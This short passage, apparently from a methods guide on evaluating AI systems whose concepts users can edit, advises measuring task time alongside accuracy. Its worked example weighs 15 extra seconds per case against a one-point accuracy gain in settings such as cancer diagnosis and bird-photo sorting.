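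Researchers should time every case from when it appears to the final answer, including cases without edits, since people may spend time inspecting the concepts without changing them. They should compare these times between whole groups, as with accuracy. Suppose editable concepts raise accuracy by one percentage point but add 15 seconds per case. Over 100 cases, users would spend 25 more minutes to get one more decision right. The extra time might be worthwhile for diagnosing cancer, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs of birds.
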